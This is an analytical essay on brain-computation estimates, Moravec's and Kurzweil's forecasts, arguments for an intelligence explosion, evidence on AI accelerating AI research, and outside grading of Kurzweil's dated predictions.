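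- **Energy.** Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature, which suggests an upper limit.
- **Communication.** Use the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of how much it computes. He discusses this only briefly.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

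Much of the disagreement is about how many operations per second to count for each synapse. With 10^14 synapses, counting one gives a total of 10^14 operations per second, and counting 1,000 gives 10^17. The higher figure makes more sense if the model has to learn and form memories as well as react. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that the exact timing of signals and the chemical surroundings of a neuron can matter, so a neuron's activity doesn't convert neatly into a number of operations. It still uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15.

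Other recent figures are higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a convenient unit rather than a claim that such a computer would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) applies two supposedly equivalent methods to one model of the brain. One gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, and the other gives 6.24 × 10^18, which is above that range.

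| Estimate | What it measures | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Function, scaled by a compromise factor | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Function, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Signals across connections | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Emulation of components | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Review of several methods | 10^15 (plausibly 10^13 to 10^17) |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Revised estimate | 10^14 |

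Matching a brain also requires memory as well as processing speed. If each synapse stores about one byte, as Moravec assumed, a brain holds 10^14 bytes, more than 1,000 times the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. Carlsmith mentions a researcher who lacked the memory to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that memory and the speed of links between chips, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains.

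### From hardware to intelligence

Suppose that one of these estimates is right. Getting from there to a forecast of intelligent machines takes three steps:

1. A computer with a brain's processing power could do what a brain does, given the right program.
2. Such computers will become cheap.
3. Once they are cheap, researchers will find the right program fairly soon.

Most of the argument is about the third step. Kurzweil calls adequate hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and hopes to get the software by studying the brain. Moravec claims that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers.

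Moravec's evidence comes largely from robot vision. A computer could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey with 10, and follow a road with 100. He also offers an explanation for why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) writes that researchers who had used $10 million machines in the 1960s were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so shrinking project budgets cancelled out the falling price of computing. After 1990 the power available to each program rose, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across the country.

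Moravec thought that chess also supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two about equal, as they were.

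This check is very weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec's 1988 estimate would make it about a third, and Kurzweil's 2001 estimate about one six-thousandth. I doubt anyone could rule out either figure by watching him play. Chess programs have also become much better at using their hardware, and a phone can now outplay Deep Blue while examining fewer positions a second.

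### Hanson's objection

Hanson pressed Moravec on the third step. Many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had tracked computing power, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought computing was the bottleneck there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the bottleneck was programs' lack of knowledge. If they were right, faster machines would not help much. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

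Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that this seemed to grant his objection, since nothing guarantees that people will acquire those terabytes as fast as chips improve. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time.

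Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a $100,000 computer of 100 MIPS. The computing power that $100,000 buys doubles every year, so each researcher's computer reaches 10^8 MIPS, his estimate for a brain, in about year 20. If all but ten researchers lose their jobs and the rest share the computing budget, each gets 100 times as much power and the hardware is ready in year 14. He didn't believe that ten people could finish the job by then, because discoveries take trial and error and some luck.

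Hanson seems to have won this part of the exchange. If AI needs many trials by human researchers, its pace depends on people as well as machines, and Moravec's model did not include how many trials were necessary or how fast researchers could run them. But Moravec had a good answer to people who thought hardware hardly mattered. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a human's, and nobody expects better thinking to give a mouse human intelligence. AI programs had been running on computers with a hundred-millionth of the power he estimated they would need to match a human brain.

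### Training costs more than running

Modern AI has made it harder to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of computing power. A neural network gets most of its knowledge from training, in which engineers run it on a huge number of examples and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after each batch. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computing power and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write.

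It is also far more expensive than using the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), and six per parameter for each token of training. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters and their training text at about 10^13 tokens. Taking the larger size, and assuming that the network uses every parameter for every token:

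Running: 2 × 10^12 operations per token

Training: 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations

A cheap computer that matched Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle run this model at 500 tokens a second, if it had enough memory, but would need about 1,900 years to train it.

Moravec partly anticipated this when he predicted that factories would train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, then copy the results into any number of robots. Yet in the same paper he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when ordinary humans were available so cheaply, and that AI would have to wait for affordable machines. His own point about copying undermines this argument, because a company can spread the cost of one training run over millions of users. Developers did not have to wait for brain-equivalent computing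 to cost $1,000, although that price affects how widely people can use AI.

Hanson's worry about knowledge also still applies. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, so the largest models train on at least 10,000 times as much language. Faster chips made it possible to use all that text, but people had to write it first. Even one of Moravec's examples, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

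### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that reasoning, which people find hard, is easier for machines than perception and movement, which people find easy. Moravec pictures human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Evolution made us extremely good at the peak abilities because they mattered for survival over a very long time.

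Moravec's estimates of computing power help to explain the order in which machines catch up with people at different tasks. He rates the brain at 10^14 instructions a second, but a person doing sums by hand manages less than one, so even a primitive computer is faster. He guesses that Kasparov used his brain much more efficiently at chess, and a machine needed 3 × 10^12 instructions a second to beat him. The brain wastes very little of its capacity in vision, so a machine needs roughly the full 10^14 to match it. In 1996 a theorem-proving program found a proof that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years, running on a 50-MIPS computer that had, by Moravec's conversion, about half the power of a housefly's brain.

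The pattern has held up fairly well. In 2024 Kurzweil reported that AI systems wrote essays and passed bar exams, but household robots were still struggling with chores. The company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, with plans for human operators to take control remotely when the robot met a task it could not do. Perception has been less of an obstacle than the paradox might suggest, and by 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

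Moravec was less successful with social interaction, which he placed among the abilities machines would master last. Chatbots could hold a convincing conversation before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. The supply of data might explain this order, which computing power alone does not. The internet contained trillions of words of conversation, but there was no comparable record of what people did with their hands. Moravec hoped a commercial robot industry would fill this gap, because a robot has to deal with the physical world to be worth buying, whereas a computer's user can handle that part.

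## What "the singularity" means and the arguments for it

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or stops being defined, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann apparently first applied the word to history, in a conversation in the 1950s about the ever faster pace of technology. Later writers have used it for a process in which machines improve machines, for a limit on what people can predict, and for a period of very steep growth. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) acknowledges that there are "many different definitions".

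### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this passage as the origin of the phrase. Good based his argument on a cause, machines taking over the work of improving machines, rather than on a historical trend.

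Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people could know about the future. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" (quoted in *How's that Singularity coming along?*). He argued that events would then depend on minds cleverer than ours, and our models of the future would stop working. He had met this problem as a novelist, when he could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself.

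Vinge's limit on prediction is compatible with almost any rate of growth. It is also only partial, since a person playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, though he had also said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. He never regarded it as certain, and a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, considered futures without it. He suspected that slower progress might reduce humanity's chances of surviving the century, because the threats from war and scarce resources would remain.

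For Kurzweil, the Singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. He accepts that it involves no mathematical break, so it looks like a rupture in history only to people with unenhanced brains. He also thinks Vinge's limit on what we can know about life after the Singularity is too strict, because humans can reason abstractly enough to say something meaningful about it.

Kurzweil includes Good's mechanism. He imagines scientists becoming a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and making a century of progress in an hour. That figure counts only the speed, since a million hours is about 114 years. But he treats self-improving minds as the next stage of a curve that has been rising for a long time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that this curve comes from a period when human engineers did the designing, and that it would be odd if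 it still fitted once much faster designers had replaced them.

### Fast growth and infinite growth

Take two quantities that both start at 1 and at first grow by 10 per cent a year. One grows in proportion to its size, and the other in proportion to the square of its size:

dx/dt = 0.1x, which gives x = e^(0.1t)

dx/dt = 0.1x², which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

| Year | Growth in proportion to x | Growth in proportion to x² |
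|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

An exponential that doubles every 6.9 years keeps the same doubling time however large it gets, and it is finite at every date. The double exponential that Kurzweil fits to the history of computing is also finite at every date. A quantity that grows hyperbolically might take 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In the simplest case, dx/dt = x², a quantity that starts at x0 becomes infinite at time 1/x0.

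Squaring is not essential. As with φ in the modified version of Kurzweil's model, any power above 1 is enough. If dx/dt = kx^p, with p above 1, x becomes infinite at:

t = 1 / ((p − 1) × k × x0^(p − 1))

With p = 1.1 and the same initial growth rate of 10 per cent, that date is a hundred years away instead of ten. An explosion in the mathematical sense can therefore be quite slow, while ordinary exponential growth with a short doubling time can transform a society within a few years.

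In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an argument for the faster kind of growth. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Nothing physical can do this, so the equation must fail at some point, and the practical question is how far growth gets before then. Good's argument requires machines to far surpass us, which they could do at a finite speed.

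### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
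2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion would still hold if Kurzweil's dates were wrong by a hundred years.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. A critic could reject the emulation argument and still accept the one about evolution.

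The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers says they need an extendible method, one that yields more intelligence when improved. Parents already create human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody can refine that method until it produces superhuman intelligence. Simply copying a brain might not be extendible either, although the copy could run faster. Machine learning looks much more extendible, since developers can add data and computing power or find better training methods.

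The third premise applies the same step repeatedly. If AI+ is better than us at designing AI, it can design something better than we could, and its successor can do better again. A gain of 10 per cent per generation would multiply ability by about 117 after 50 generations. This argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. One ability that can amplify itself is enough for his argument, even if intelligence is not a single quantity, provided that the other abilities we care about roughly keep up with it.

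Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their abilities in this way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the main obstacles would probably involve motivation rather than capacity. Allowing for defeaters makes the premises easier to accept but limits what they prove. Someone who expects governments to ban such machines could accept the whole argument and still predict that AI++ will never exist.

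### Can each generation build a better one?

Suppose the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation builds a better one, but the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers this possibility and replies that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have invented nothing of the kind. This suggests that early gains could be large, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the fiftieth generation, when the easier discoveries are gone.

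The philosopher David Thorstad makes diminishing returns one of his main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that progress depends on several inputs, and that the scarcest one can limit it. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. He thinks a claim as dramatic as the singularity needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

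Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate how a bottleneck would work. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. The result would be what the paper calls a growth spurt, followed by a stall until AI learns to improve the other process too.

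The objection from diminishing returns, that each improvement is harder to achieve than the last, has a good reply. Chips kept improving even though each doubling needed more researchers, because companies kept hiring them. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers would be programs, and each improvement would make them better or cheaper to run. Progress would slow only if the problems got harder faster than the supply of research grew.

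Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing developers need to reach a given level of ability. The question is how much a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up further improvements, with outside inputs such as human researchers held fixed:

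Total = direct effect + (effect of AI ability on new improvements × effect of efficiency on AI ability)

The total plays the same role as the power p in the growth equation. If it is above 1, growth speeds up by itself, and if it is below 1, proportional growth slows down unless people keep adding resources. The direct effect has been well below 1 in fields from farming to semiconductors, so Thorstad is right that growth in ordinary technology does not speed up by itself. The remaining dispute is whether the second term, the effect of AI doing some of the research, is large enough to bring the total above 1.

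Enthusiasts tend to answer these objections by describing how much research AI systems could do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people. If they never stopped for nights or weekends, each would do roughly 50 times as much as a person in a week. That would remove a shortage of labour, but it wouldn't speed up experiments delayed by a lack of chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An attempt to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments was inconclusive, which leaves Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks stronger than the one about diminishing returns.

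*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement and the resulting increase in research ability. Better software might help researchers within days, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. A feedback loop could therefore be strong enough to accelerate and still take years to have much effect.

These arguments don't show that a bottleneck would arrive early. In a note on the economics paper, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, lists several reasons why an acceleration might stop. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and does not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Growth that multiplied AI's abilities a thousandfold before it ended would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would be enough for the intelligence explosion Good described.

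### Objections that apply to only one of them

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* raises a difficulty for Good that hardly affects Kurzweil. It assumes that 30,000 people in cognitive science together improve their models of intelligence at the pace of Moore's law. One person's share is minute, so a single human-level AI working on itself would make almost no progress. It would improve faster by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware each year. Kurzweil can accept this because the growth he describes comes from a whole economy of inventors and buyers. Good can reply that his machine is far beyond human level by definition, and that a company with one human-level program could run 30,000 copies if it could pay for the computers.

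Several objections to Kurzweil don't apply to Good's argument. Good never claimed that history has been accelerating since the Big Bang, so it doesn't matter to his argument who picked the milestones. His argument also doesn't require chips to keep getting cheaper, since a machine could still find better algorithms for the hardware it had. Physical limits are eventually a problem for both arguments. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) analyses limits on computation that would restrict self-improvement, but such limits matter only if they fall near human ability rather than far above it.

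Diminishing returns weaken Good's and Kurzweil's arguments in different ways. If the total elasticity stays below 1, Good's explosion does not happen. Kurzweil's exponential growth could continue as long as people keep increasing the money and talent they put into research, but he would have to give up the second exponential. If the total goes above 1, Good is right and Kurzweil's dates are probably too late.

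### Would cheap computing transform the economy?

The Australian economist John Quiggin doubts that explosive economic growth must follow even if computers keep getting cheaper. He first made this argument in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

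Quiggin describes two possible outcomes if computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. In the first, computers would do much the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing would become a tiny part of the economy, its contribution to growth would fade towards zero, and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. In the second, digital methods would spread to one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications. Quiggin says that productivity there grew at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, and then technical progress jumped to about 70 per cent a year around 1990, a rate that would multiply output by 14 in five years.

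The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If the elasticity is constant, total spending on computing is proportional to:

price^(1 − elasticity)

If the price of computing falls a thousandfold, spending on it quadruples when the elasticity of demand is 1.2 and falls to a quarter when it is 0.8. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity is almost exactly 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the real figure was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay close to 1 because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computing. Thorstad later used much the same observation to argue against the singularity.

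Quiggin's argument is a serious problem for Kurzweil, who predicts a transformation of the whole economy. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* explains, Kurzweil's economics rests on growth in labour productivity, and cheap computers cannot raise productivity much if most work makes little use of them. The argument is less of a problem for Good. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with everything else. In their model, the narrow abilities could accelerate while ordinary economic output did not. Still, someone has to pay for the experiments, so an intelligence explosion inside a few companies would be hard to sustain once their investors lost patience.

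In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (late November 2026), Quiggin applied the argument to the AI boom. AI could grow until it takes over the economy, or it could transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unaffected. In the second case, he expected investors to lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found this outcome "a bit more plausible" but said that nobody could be certain. This conclusion is more cautious than the earlier essay's, and probably right, because an elasticity estimated from past uses of computers may not apply to machines that can do new kinds of work.

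### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to put numbers into their condition. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Rearranged, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

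The paper estimated the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Other studies implied a value of about 6.5 for the last term, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep growth from slowing, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Using AI engineers' reports about their own work, the paper estimated that each point had raised research productivity by around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. At that rate, tripling efficiency makes research 1.9 times as productive, less than the threefold increase needed.

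Different estimates could easily change this conclusion. The paper cites another estimate, that the efficiency of the whole model-building process improves tenfold a year. If this figure replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop is already strong enough. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumed, which would push the threshold back up. The 9 per cent figure is just as uncertain, because surveys of how much AI speeds up technical work range from 1.4 times to about 4 times and mostly rely on self-assessment. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose". The authors do think the feedback has been getting stronger.

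In November 2026 METR published a study based on much better access. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models and records of computing use. They also interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

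METR's overall estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. People still led the research, mainly using AI as an assistant.

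Earlier estimates were lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku one because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Because the data also changed, the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not cleanly measure six weeks of acceleration.

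In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees gave their answers little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. If the true figure was even half that, most of the gain was not showing up in the finished models, as one would expect from Thorstad's bottlenecks. Yet METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would prevent further progress over the following year. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

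Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

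Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. The data do not support a date that precise. One increase in pace could come from a loop that has passed the threshold, or from a single large gain from coding agents that will fade as the remaining problems get harder. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see whether each gain in ability speeds up research more than the last one did, across several generations of models.

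## The dated forecasts and what has happened

Kurzweil and Moravec dated their forecasts, which many futurists avoid doing, and many of those dates have passed. The table lists the main forecasts, but includes only a sample from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
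|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil** | | | |
| Computer beats the world chess champion | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Supercomputer does 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2009 | About three years late |
| Self-driving cars | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2009 | Wrong; driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities by 2025 |
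| Life expectancy over 100 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2019 | Wrong; about 79 in the United States |
| Virtual reality with fully convincing touch | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2019 | Wrong |
| Human-level AI | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and later books | 2029 | Open |
| Microscopic robots link brains to the cloud | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 2030s | Open; nobody has built one |
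| The Singularity | *The Singularity Is Near* | 2045 | Open |
| **Moravec** | | | |
| General-purpose robots | *Mind Children* | About 2000 | Wrong |
| Brain-equivalent supercomputer | *Mind Children* | About 2010 | Early, on his 1988 estimate of the brain |
| Brain-equivalent personal computer | *Mind Children* | About 2030 | Open; the processing power is close |
| Robots comparable to lizards, mice, monkeys and people | *Robot* | 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040 | Lizards and mice late, the rest open |

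Both men did well on raw computing power. Moravec did badly on robots, and Kurzweil did badly on medicine and virtual reality.

### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his expectations changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and concluded that a machine would need about 10^12 operations a second to match the brain. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this. He then estimated twenty years, if AI received the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories.

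That didn't happen either. By the mid-1980s he had stopped counting on a special project and was waiting for ordinary computers to get cheap enough. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13, and expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised the estimate again, to 10^14. But computing had been getting cheaper faster than he expected, so he kept the 2030 date and lowered the machine's price to $1,000.

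His expected date therefore slipped from about 1984 to about 2000, then to 2020 or 2030, where it has stayed. The early changes came mostly because he misjudged who would pay. Half a century later, the investors whose data centres worry Quiggin are funding something like the 1974 project.

The hardware forecasts in *Mind Children* held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, this matched the computing power of a human brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think. His company's vehicles were running on about 10^9 operations a second, which he rated as equal to the brainpower of a guppy.

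In *Robot*, Moravec laid out four generations of machines. The lizard-like robots would do many different chores but learn nothing, the mouse-like ones would learn from success and failure, the monkey-like ones would rehearse actions in a mental model of the world, and the human-like ones would reason. He expected each generation to build on the one before. But machines could reason before they could do housework, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, so delays in the early stages have been surprisingly little help in predicting when the last one would come.

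### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent. He still quoted this figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss.

By "essentially correct" Kurzweil means that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but was likely to within a year or two. He argues that he made predictions by the decade, and that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries. This defence is sometimes reasonable. One critic called him "laughably wrong" for predicting a supercomputer capable of 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2009, when the fastest machine in 2010 managed about an eighth of that. IBM had one of roughly the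 predicted speed running in 2012, and a three-year error is pretty good for a forecast made in the 1990s. But Kurzweil also told Fortune that 78 per cent of the predictions were right "exactly to the year", which is hard to reconcile with his defence that the dates were only approximate.

The number of predictions in a book also depends on how one counts them. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie reports that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 102 of them (94.4 per cent) correct or essentially correct. Within a year the count had risen to 147 and the score had fallen to 86 per cent.

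How a grader divides the text into predictions can matter more than how strict the grader is. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions would record one failure and one success. But hardly anyone in 1999 expected engineers to rebuild every local road within ten years, so the success should count for little.

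### A dozen computers

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", connected by a local network. He marked this as essentially correct. As evidence, he described a person at a desk with a phone, a digital camera, a music player and a wireless headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and a printer in front of them.

That makes six devices. Kurzweil gets "close to a dozen" by pointing out that many devices contain more than one computer, and adds that chips with several processing cores would soon take the number past twelve. The grade therefore depends on three words:

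- **"Computers."** If every processor counts, the prediction was nearly true in 2009. If only whole devices count, it was false, and it is still false for most people in 2026.
- **"Around."** Two of the six devices are on the desk. Without them, the person has four.
- **"Typically."** Few people in 2009 carried a separate phone, camera and music player all at once, and smartphones were about to make this rarer.

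Rennie counted phones, music players and even bank cards with chips, but doubted that many people carried a dozen such devices, or that many of the devices were networked, apart from a phone and its earpiece. He is right on an ordinary reading of the forecast. Kurzweil imagined many small specialised computers spread over the body, but people ended up with one that did nearly everything.

The same problem affects other grades. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. But when he graded the prediction that people would mainly use portable computers, he relied on sales of laptops, all of which have keyboards. Both predictions are correct under the broad definition, but few readers in 1999 would have guessed that he meant it.

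### The outside assessments

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a more independent test. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people worked with him directly, and a separate group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering website. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 weakly true, 10 undecidable, 15 weakly false and 52 false.

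| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Undecidable | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He did not think a score of 30 or 40 per cent was bad, since many of the predictions were quite specific and a random guess would rarely have come true. But nobody collected a comparable list from other people in 1999, so we can't say how much better Kurzweil's score is than an informed guesser's would have been. The assessors were volunteers who may have been wrong about which technologies existed, and they often disagreed on the 2019 statements.

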